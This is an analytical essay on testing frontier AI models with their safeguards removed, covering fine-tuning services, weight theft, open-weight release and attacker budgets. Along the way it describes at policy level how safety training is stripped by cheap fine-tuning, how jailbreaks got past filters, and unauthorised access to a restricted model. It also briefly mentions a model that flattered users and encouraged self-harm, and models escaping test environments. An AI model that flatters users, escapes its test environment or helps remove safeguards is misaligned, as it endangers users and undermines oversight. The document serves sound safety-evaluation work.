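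Fine-tuning sold by cloud partners is easier to overlook. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's company blog, told current customers that they could keep training those two OpenAI models, and that Microsoft was the only place to do it. Hundreds of customers had been using fine-tuned versions. So when a developer says it doesn't offer fine-tuning for a model, a partner may still offer it. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed this by requiring contracts that hold partners to the same or similar safety measures. If a partner sells fine-tuning, testers have to use the partner's service, because its filters and limits may differ from the developer's.

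Developers may also decide to offer fine-tuning after a model's release. A safety test of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at its release could reasonably have left out fine-tuning by customers, but it would have been out of date within months. Developers don't have to test for every product they might one day sell. Because they decide when a fine-tuning service opens, they can wait to test until they plan to open one, as long as they run the test before the first customer uploads any data. Until then, they should state in their safety reports that the results assume no outsider can train the model, so that a later product team knows the results don't cover the new service.

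## The second ground: theft of the weights

Even if a developer doesn't sell fine-tuning, someone could still steal the model's weights. Customers mostly can't fine-tune the strongest closed models, so an attacker who wants to fine-tune one before its developer publishes the weights would usually have to steal them. How much this should worry a safety tester depends on who could steal the weights and what they would gain.

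### What a thief gets that a jailbreaker doesn't

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes measures besides filtering and monitoring that protect the company's first models under ASL-3, its stronger set of safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $26,000 for a jailbreak that works across a whole subject, and hires companies to watch black markets for other jailbreaks. When it learns of a new jailbreak, it can train an updated filter in 30 to 40 minutes, but testing and installing it can take days.

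All of this depends on Anthropic running the model. A stolen copy comes with only the refusal training, which the thief can remove by fine-tuning. Anthropic's black-market searches might still find a stolen copy for sale, but they couldn't stop the buyer from using it.

A public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier version of its filters gives an idea of how much more a thief could get from a model than a jailbreaker could. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. Graders awarded points for useful details. Successful jailbreaks averaged about 4.8 points per question. A helpful-only model averaged about 7.0 and scored higher on seven of the eight questions. Part of the gap arose because participants moved on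 as soon as they had a passing answer.

Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. A thief could get the better-quality answers every day from the start, whereas Anthropic predicted in 2025 that an effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

A safeguards-off test measures this advantage reasonably well, though not what the thief could add by training the model for the weapon.

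### Which thieves a developer can stop

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security for weights by the kind of attack each should usually stop. The table compares these levels with the ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The match is approximate because Anthropic drew up its own list of attackers.

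| RAND level | Attack it should usually stop | Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs | Covers these |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Covers these |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders | Covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but not insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights |
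| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies | Covers state attacks only if they are broad and untargeted |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Doesn't cover these |

The ASL-3 standard also doesn't cover about ten non-state groups that have state-like resources and can build new attacks from zero-days, which are security flaws still unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders on May 14, 2025, the same month it first released a model under ASL-3. Before that, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones.

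*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's second Risk Report, relays Anthropic's view that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new chains of zero-day flaws. That seems to put the whole industry below SL4. But this is one developer's opinion of its rivals, and outsiders can do little to check it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also commented on the report, complained that the quality of weight security matters a lot and "is still stuck at ASL-3".

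Anthropic has substantial controls, ten of which it listed in its February 2026 Risk Report. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. Limits on how fast data can leave the network make copying a file of several terabytes slower and easier to notice. The system rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if an attacker has stolen a valid login. The August report also lists ten controls but, as rud.is points out, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

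Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computing sites, some with less mature security than others, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are improving. Anthropic's other safeguards also make stealing the weights more attractive, because stricter checks on customers and better defences against copying a model through its answers make it harder to get unguarded use of the model in other ways.

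### Leaks and unauthorised access so far

No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known as of December 2026, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. The developer still has its own copy after a theft, so it may not notice, and if it does, it may not tell the public. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, noted in its coverage of AI models escaping their test environments that no rule in force requires developers to disclose such events publicly, whereas California requires disclosure of data breaches. A framework hosted by Anthropic lists unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident, alongside a loss of control that kills or injures someone.

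The best-known leaks began with people who had received the weights legitimately. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted a download link on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said it was a version of one of the company's older models, leaked by an employee of an early customer.

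What happened to NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools, is closer to outright theft. Intruders broke into its code repositories in October 2022, and its image-generating model was soon circulating online. Hobbyists retrained the leaked model and merged it with others, as they did with LLaMA, until much of the anime-style image generation that people did at home used models descended from it.

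These cases show that once a copy of a model's weights gets out, people start fine-tuning it. They also show that weights can leak from any organisation that holds them, which would include an outside tester if a developer handed them over. They don't show how hard it would be to steal a model like Claude Mythos 5, because Meta had already sent LLaMA to outsiders and NovelAI was a much smaller target than a frontier developer.

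In 2026, outsiders gained access to one of Anthropic's most restricted models without getting its weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had planned to let only a limited number of companies test the model. According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group was an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location with the help of information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

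The technology news site The Next Web reported that the group showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. The group apparently hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

Anthropic's August report describes an incident that may be the same one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets software send requests to a model. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, with no filters blocking dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and cut off access within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data.

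That 90-minute response would have been impossible if the contractors had copied the file. They were sending prompts to a model on machines that Anthropic controlled, so they couldn't retrain it and Anthropic could shut them out. The case provides little evidence about the extra controls on the weights, but it shows that a developer can lose track of who is using its most sensitive model. While investigating its vendors, Anthropic also found that about 50,000 of their workers had used its models for eleven months without the biological filters. It concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely.

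### How Anthropic's 2025 policy relied on the test

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, testing and security were not separate protections against some thieves, so if one failed, the other could not be relied on to work.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic excluded state hackers who specifically target the company, and about ten comparable groups, from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It did so because it expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". If that testing wrongly showed that a stolen model would be of little use to these attackers, the standard still didn't require security that could stop them from stealing it.

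Whenever Anthropic moved a model up to ASL-3, it had to run this further test to confirm that the model was well short of the next threshold. A model would reach the next weapons threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already had expert teams, for example by designing a new weapon.

Under the policy, testers were to follow the same procedures as in the first assessment. These were meant to determine whether the model was likely to reach a threshold if people improved it with "widely accessible" techniques. Anthropic defined those as techniques a moderately resourced group could use without building large amounts of custom infrastructure or relying on confidential information.

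A state agency able to break into a leading AI company could well have the infrastructure and the confidential information. Records from an old weapons programme, for instance, might be better training data than anything a civilian tester could collect. The policy required only the basic fine-tuning described earlier, so it tested against a weaker attacker than the thief it was supposed to rule out.

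The policy could also be read more strictly. It said testers should have enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers, and when the attacker is a state programme, that could mean training a copy of the model on the best weapons-related data available. But a team could meet the policy's minimum without doing so. In the invented example from earlier, only the trained copy passed the danger mark. A developer that ran only the safeguards-off test would conclude that a state thief had little to gain and leave that thief out of its security plans, even though the thief could train the stolen model past the danger mark.

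The policy put insiders with access to the weights out of scope in a footnote and gave no comparable argument about testing for them. An engineer who can copy the weights isn't necessarily a biologist, so the model might help that person a great deal. Anthropic's explanation at the time was that known weapons become a serious danger when large numbers of people have unguarded access. That reasoning supports excluding an insider who keeps the copy, but not one who posts it online.

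The test matters even more for models under ASL-2, the lighter set of protections. ASL-2 security only has to stop most opportunistic attackers, so Anthropic's judgement that these models would be little help to a thief has to hold for organised criminals as well as states.

### What changed in the 2026 reports

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report considers two ways theft could lead to a weapon. The thief might use the stolen model privately, or strip out the safeguards and make the model widely available, so that someone else uses it. Anthropic judged both unlikely. It thought stealing the weights would be very challenging for "the vast majority of attackers", and that a thief who spread the model would also have to do so before Anthropic noticed and shut it down.

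The February 2026 report has the same two scenarios, but it changes the "vast majority" of attackers to "the majority". Anthropic gives no reason for the change, and it may not be significant. In both reports, the danger is a copy of the model without its safeguards, and neither scenario includes a thief who trains the copy to be better at weapons work. The argument about shutting down the stolen model also applies better to a website that sells access to it than to a file. Meta sent takedown requests after the LLaMA leak, but people kept sharing the weights.

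Anthropic's reason for excluding state attackers changed more clearly. In 2025, the company expected testing to confirm that these attackers would gain little. In February 2026, it said that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The 2026 reason means only that Anthropic can't stop these attackers. Both reasons could be true, but only the 2025 one makes it safe to exclude them, because it means that nobody needs to stop them.

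By August, the 2025 reason looked weaker, because Anthropic thought its models might significantly help well-resourced attackers. The models still fell short of the threshold for new biological weapons, but Anthropic had rewritten that threshold in May. The old threshold, as The Next Web noted, covered models that could "significantly help" such attackers, while the new one covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts.

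Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security for models above the new threshold. For its own models at that level, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. A model just below the threshold can therefore give well-resourced attackers significant help, even though the policy doesn't recommend security that would keep them out. If fine-tuning would push the model over the threshold, a tester who doesn't fine-tune it will miss that the stronger recommendation applies.

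The attackers in the 2026 policy aren't quite the same as the state hackers Anthropic excluded in 2025. Anthropic has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, which might be unable to break into an AI company by itself. But a state that can break in could easily assemble such a team, or might already have one.

Anthropic rates the overall risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. In February it reasoned that someone would have to make a well-resourced attempt in violation of international agreements, succeed in developing the weapon, and then use it or let it escape. It thought each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. That is a reasonable argument about how often people would try, but it can't replace measuring how much the model would help those who did.

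### The dispute over cloud companies

Anthropic's standard does cover corporate espionage teams, but some critics doubt that the company could stop the best-placed ones. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this case in November 2025 in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic runs its models in many data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are on those companies' machines. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, that company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It is very hard to protect a computer's memory from someone with that access.

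Habryka didn't think such a theft was especially likely. He put the chance at about 50% that at least one of the three companies had a team able to do it, and at about 6% that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic's policy promised protection from corporate spies and made no exception for the companies hosting the model, but he didn't consider Anthropic's choice very reckless. In a postscript he suggested, with little confidence, that Anthropic's new arrangement with Microsoft might also have put the weights within reach of many attackers below state level, because he understood Microsoft's data-centre security to be worse than its rivals'.

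Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He later pointed to the May 2025 change that excluded sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy. As he reads it, someone at a partner company who has access to the systems is an insider. He doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from their partners, and said his main concern with models at that level was individual terrorists and small groups.

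Habryka found this use of "insider" unnatural. He understood it to cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked had pictured 50 to 100. Karnofsky disagreed that so many people at the partners had authorised access. Habryka answered that the policy refers to access to systems that process the weights, which is broader than permission to handle the weights themselves. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

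The wording is still not very clear. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, without saying whether a cloud company's staff count. Version 3.4 does address rival companies directly for models that can automate research. Companies wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights if they were all bound by credible industry-wide safety rules.

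On the evidence in the exchange, Habryka has the better reading of the 2025 text, since a policy that covers corporate spies would normally include an explicit exception if the corporations with the most access were meant to be left out. Karnofsky has a good answer on the weapons risk, which is that a cloud company that stole Claude would presumably want to compete with Anthropic and wouldn't train the model to make a pathogen. But a hostile employee or an intruder in the same data centre might. The fewer attackers the security can be shown to stop, the more the developer needs to know what a stolen model could do after further training.

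### Would a thief who could steal the model need it?

One objection to testing models as if they had been stolen is that the people most able to steal a frontier model need it least. A government that can break into Anthropic can probably also hire virologists. If so, evaluators who fine-tune a model as a state thief might would exaggerate the danger, because the state could have built a biological weapon without the model.

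This is right for some weapons, since a state with a stockpile of a known agent gains little from instructions for making it. It is less convincing for new weapons, where specialists are scarce even for governments. Anthropic gives hundreds as an example of how many people in the world have the necessary expertise, and a state may not be able to recruit any of them. A criminal group might also be very good at getting into networks but know nothing about growing a virus.

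Hardware is a more practical obstacle, because frontier models need specialised chips, which a thief has to find without attracting attention. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. He sees a possible exception for a model that the public couldn't previously use and that offers the best performance for its price. Models that developers hold back as dangerous could fit that description.

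Someone making a weapon needs much less hardware than a company serving millions of customers, though. Anthropic's scenario involves dozens of questions over some months. A hypothetical two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of two servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, equipment that many companies rent. Training the model takes more computing power than running it, and how much more depends on the method and the thief's budget. The need for hardware probably rules out most lone attackers, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

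A thief may also want to keep the theft secret. A state intelligence service that stole a rival country's best model would have good reason not to sell or share it, since the developer might then discover the break-in and fix the weakness that the service could use to steal the next model. On this view, a stolen model would stay with a few professionals and never reach the terrorists whom Anthropic worries about most.

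Secrecy would limit how many people have access, but not what the thief does in private. It would also delay any response, because nobody would know one was needed. To keep access limited, the thief would have to keep the secret for as long as the model remains dangerous, and the thief's own staff could copy the file, as an employee of Mistral's customer did. A criminal group has less reason for secrecy than a state, since it may have stolen the weights to sell them. An insider with a grievance might want everyone to have them.

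Resale and onward leaks also weaken the argument that capable thieves don't need the model, because the thief, the person who fine-tunes the model and the person who uses it can all be different people. Fine-tuning a frontier model takes skill and computing power, but someone only has to do it once. After that, anyone with a copy of the fine-tuned model and enough hardware to run it, or with access to a server running it, can use it without knowing how to train a model.

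So when testing what theft could lead to, evaluators shouldn't assume a single attacker who is equally skilled at everything. Skilled people should train the copy, and evaluators should then measure how much it helps both novices and experts. A state's virologists might gain little from the trained model while a small group with basic technical training gains a lot, and a trial with only experts would miss that.

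## The third ground: later release as an open-weight model

A developer can also give attackers the weights by publishing them. Companies can have ordinary reasons for publishing a model they once kept closed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several benefits to users: they can run an open model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to their work and count on it not changing. But publication gives everyone the access that an attacker would otherwise have to steal. The developer has to decide whether to test for that access while the model is still closed.

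### Why a release is permanent

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this rollback with the case of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing their copies. Taking the model down would only have made it harder for new users to find.

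Testing a closed model through its developer's service mostly measures safeguards that stop working once the weights are released. Only the model's own refusals remain, and in recent open-weight models these have been weak even before any fine-tuning. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude, but Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and some of Claude's protection presumably came from filters on Anthropic's servers.

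If the developer in the invented example published the weights because the model scored 50 as deployed, people could raise the score to 68 by removing the refusals and to 85, above the danger mark, by training the model. Someone would very probably at least remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are already available.

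### Closed models that became open

Elon Musk's company xAI has the clearest record of releasing the weights of models that it first offered as a service. It released Grok-1 in March 2024, according to the business news site People Matters. In August 2025 it released Grok 2.5, which Musk described as "our best model last year". In a post quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*, he added that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. That would have been around February 2026, but it's unclear whether xAI released it then.

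The Chinese company Moonshot moves much faster. On October 23, 2026, it began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release the full weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot kept the promise, so the model was closed for twelve days. The company had announced a similar delay for Kimi K3.

Retiring a model doesn't make its weights public, so when OpenAI stops serving GPT-4.1 in January 2027, customers will lose access without gaining the weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps a later release possible but doesn't commit Anthropic to one.

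These cases are too few, and too concentrated in two companies, to estimate how often closed models become open. A developer's past releases and announcements are a better guide to whether it will release a model's weights. Testers had strong reason to treat Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model from its first day, but much less to expect that Anthropic will release Claude's weights.

Testers also need to check which weights a company is publishing. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were new, so their release didn't make the weights of GPT-4o or any other ChatGPT model public. Fine-tuning GPT-4o wouldn't have shown how dangerous gpt-oss could become, which is why OpenAI ran the test on gpt-oss. So even if a company has published open models for years, that alone isn't a reason to run this test on its closed ones.

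A release under a familiar name may still contain different weights. For Grok-1, xAI published the raw model from the first stage of training, before the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. For Grok 2.5, the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry lists weights for the finished model but none for the raw one. A test of the chatbot would therefore have covered the Grok 2.5 release much better than the Grok-1 release.

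### The case for waiting until the developer decides to publish

A developer with no plans to release a model's weights can reasonably say that it will run the fine-tuned test if it changes its mind, because it controls the release date, as it does with a fine-tuning service.

The later test would probably be better too. Testers would have the training methods and data that attackers have by then, whereas an early test would go out of date and need repeating before release. They could also compare the model with the open-weight models available at the time. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, releasing another adds little risk. If open-weight models take six or seven months to match the best closed ones, a leading closed model that its developer publishes after a year would have been overtaken about five months earlier. Grok 2.5 was roughly in this position, and an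 expensive test in 2024 might have given xAI very little information that mattered in August 2025.

That comparison has to cover the specific danger. An old model could score lower on general benchmarks and still be the best model available for a particular kind of virology, perhaps because its developer had unusual training data.

One reply is that early test results can inform the decision to release the weights. Musk announced the open-weight release of Grok 3 half a year ahead. A developer that makes such a promise before testing may have to break it publicly if the test goes badly, and will be under pressure to interpret a borderline result favorably.

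Early results can also help the developer decide how to train its next model. Casper and colleagues explain that models learn most of their core knowledge in the first, main round of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. A developer that intends to publish could instead filter dangerous material out of the training data. One filtering method took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for whole areas of science than for narrow topics, and researchers have had mixed results with it. If a developer discovers the problem only when it is about to publish, it can still hold the model back, but filtering the data at that point would mean training a new model from scratch.

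Another reply is that the developer may no longer be able to run the test. After three years, the people who built the helpful-only version may have left, and the company's current software may not be able to train the old model. This would make the test slower and more expensive, but the model would stay closed while the company rebuilt what it needed. The main danger is that the company would skip the test because it had become inconvenient. Storing the helpful-only version, the training code and the test questions would prevent most of these problems and cost much less than a full fine-tuned test.

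A sale or bankruptcy is harder to plan for, because the new owner might not feel bound by the old owner's voluntary policy. It might publish the model to win customers, or sell copies to pay creditors. This risk is hypothetical, but it weakens a promise to test later, which is useful only while the company that made it controls the weights. An early test result would at least let a buyer or a regulator know what the weights could do. A contract that forbids release without a test, or an instruction to delete the weights, would probably be more effective, because a careless buyer could ignore the result.

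On balance, waiting to test is reasonable if the developer has no plans to publish the weights, has committed to testing before any release and has kept what the test requires. It is no longer reasonable once there is a release date. Moonshot's twelve days would have been very little time to train a frontier model for dangerous tasks, test it and act on the result, so a developer on that schedule should finish the test before it opens the service. An outside evaluation after release can't make up for a missing test, because it can warn defenders but comes too late to affect the release. In July, for example, AISI planned to evaluate Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights.

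### Using a closed model to forecast open ones

Testing a fine-tuned version of a closed model might be useful even if nobody steals or publishes that model. Other companies' open-weight models tend to reach the same level some months later, so the test could show what anyone will soon be able to build.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay on a general index of AI ability by finding the first publicly available closed model to match the best open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI has published similar estimates, collected in *Open-weight models*. Its cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The most recent comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably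 to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), had the models attack simulated computer networks.

| Source | Ability | Date of estimate | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 93 days |
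| AISI | Cybersecurity | December 2026 | About 5 months, from the release of Mythos 5 in June to Kimi's weights in November |

Some of the variation comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and the gap grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure may be more accurate.

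The cybersecurity evidence is also limited, because some of the scores come from only a few tests, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief*. They report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171.

These estimates mostly compare models as their developers released them. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A forecast of what attackers could do should also include what they would gain from fine-tuning, and the reason to fine-tune the closed model is to estimate that gain. In the invented example, the closed model scores 68 before fine-tuning. If an open-weight model reaches that score six months later, the forecast is that someone could fine-tune it to score about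 85.

That assumes the same training would help both models equally, which it might not, since one developer may have filtered its biology data while the other kept it. Testers could check this by taking an older closed model and a current open-weight one that scored the same before training, giving both the same training, and comparing the gains. They would also need a separate estimate of the delay in biology, because AISI says its cybersecurity results don't support conclusions about other abilities.

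A simpler option is to fine-tune the best available open-weight model. This shows directly what attackers can do now, and anyone with enough hardware can do it without a closed developer's help. Fine-tuning the closed model adds only advance notice, and if the delay is three months, a one-month test uses up a third of it. Developers can gain some time by testing before release because, as Raschka notes, their private models may reach a given score earlier than their public ones.

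Claude Mythos Preview shows how this kind of forecast can work. Fasano and colleagues say that when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it expected the ability to build sophisticated cyberattacks to spread to many other models. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had already urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users.

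Mythos Preview's existing abilities were alarming enough to prompt this work, so the case supports forecasting from closed models more than it supports fine-tuning them first.

A forecast of what models can do also doesn't predict how much harm they will cause. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that there was little public sign of change more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. He thought even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing risks without creating a new kind. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but said he was nervous about it. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For instance, an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people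 to visit a malicious website.

His example comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers had GLM-5.3 turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. With a few months' notice, people can prepare for such attacks by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. That notice would be less useful against a biological threat if the response required a new vaccine, although DNA-synthesis companies could tighten their checks on orders in that time.

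The forecast therefore supports public preparation but doesn't show that the closed model itself is a risk. A government institute may have more reason than the developer to pay for the test. If the dangerous ability is going to reach the public through another company's open-weight model, the closed model's developer can't prevent that by adding filters or guarding its own weights better. An exception would be if the other company had trained its model on the closed model's answers, in which case the remedy would be to make those answers harder to copy.

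Developers shouldn't use a forecast that open-weight models will catch up as an excuse to publish a closed model's weights early. If open-weight models are going to match it in six months, releasing its weights today would still give attackers those capabilities six months sooner and leave defenders less time to prepare.

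## Setting the attacker's budget and running the fine-tuned test

Testers who fine-tune a model must decide how much computing power to use, what data to collect and when to stop. The score depends on these decisions, which imply an attacker with certain resources, whether or not the testers state those resources. A team that spends $5,000 on training may conclude that a model is safe when a thief with $5 million could make it dangerous.

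### How much the attacker can spend

Removing a model's refusals can cost very little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing power. Doing the same to a larger model would cost more, but probably not enough to deter anyone able to steal it. The budget matters mostly for the other part of the test, where testers try to make the model more capable and could always spend a bit more.

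Anthropic's 2023 policy limited the attacker's budget to 1% of the model's training cost. An attacker got up to $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, and up to $10 million for one that cost $1 billion.

OpenAI set a dollar amount instead when it tested its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker a seven-figure budget for computing power, between $1 million and $10 million. Anthropic's rule produces the same range for models costing between $100 million and $1 billion, so the choice of approach made little difference for a leading model of 2025.

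Setting the attacker's budget as a percentage of the model's cost, rather than as a fixed sum, makes a large difference for very cheap or very expensive models. One percent of a $5 million model is $50,000, but a thief with $1 million could spend twenty times that. One percent of a $10 billion model is $100 million, far more than most criminal groups could spend on fine-tuning. Attackers don't get richer when developers spend more, so a percentage is a poor measure of their resources. It does account for bigger models usually needing more computing power for each training step, which means a fixed sum buys less training. A tester could account for both by starting with the attacker's money and calculating how much training it would buy on the model in question.

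An attacker's skill and data matter as well as money. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and good software for reinforcement learning (training by reward), who could collect relevant data but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead described the methods open to a "moderately resourced group", without specifying a budget.

Most developers describe attackers more vaguely than either. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared how the published safety policies of twelve developers described attackers as of April 2026. The AI company Magic gave one of the most specific descriptions, a malicious and talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining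 them. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker for weapons or cyberattacks.

| Policy or test | Money | Skill, data and time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Under 1% of the model's training cost | The best techniques Anthropic knows of |
| Magic, 2024 | $1 million of computing power | A talented undergraduate with three months |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No sum given | Widely accessible techniques, without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure |
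| Wallace and colleagues, August 2025 | Seven figures for computing power | Technical experts with strong training software who can collect relevant data; no time limit given |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Millions of dollars for a whole weapons programme | Recent PhDs from leading universities |

Vague labels leave testers guessing about basic choices. For example, Zhang notes that whether to let a model try each task five times or a hundred depends on how much time and money the attacker has. He proposes that developers state six things about the attacker before they test: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This also makes it harder to change the assumed attacker afterwards to suit the result.

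The budget also has to match how the attacker gets the model. A fine-tuning customer can do only what the seller allows, while a state agency that steals the weights might spend far more than $10 million. The well-resourced team in Anthropic's 2026 policy has millions of dollars, but it also has to pay for laboratories and staff, so only part of the money would go into training a model.

Testers can report results for several budgets by saving copies of the model during training and testing each one. Readers can then see what score a tenth of the budget would have produced and whether the score was still rising when the money ran out. Wallace and colleagues published a curve like this for biology, although it shows the number of training steps rather than their cost.

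### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The scores of an open-weight model from 2025 are no guide to what a closed model of late 2026 can do. The method is more useful because it doesn't depend on the weights being public.

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker wouldn't use the model as released. They took a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss and retrained it with two aims, using the training software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

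One aim of the fine-tuning was to remove the model's refusals. After some more reinforcement learning, the model refused almost no unsafe requests, and its scores held up on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The other was to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers didn't try to improve it at AI research, the remaining danger OpenAI's policy tracks, because the model was far from the policy's threshold and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

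For biology, OpenAI combined public question sets with its own and trained gpt-oss to browse the web while it worked. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had o3, one of its closed models, put errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

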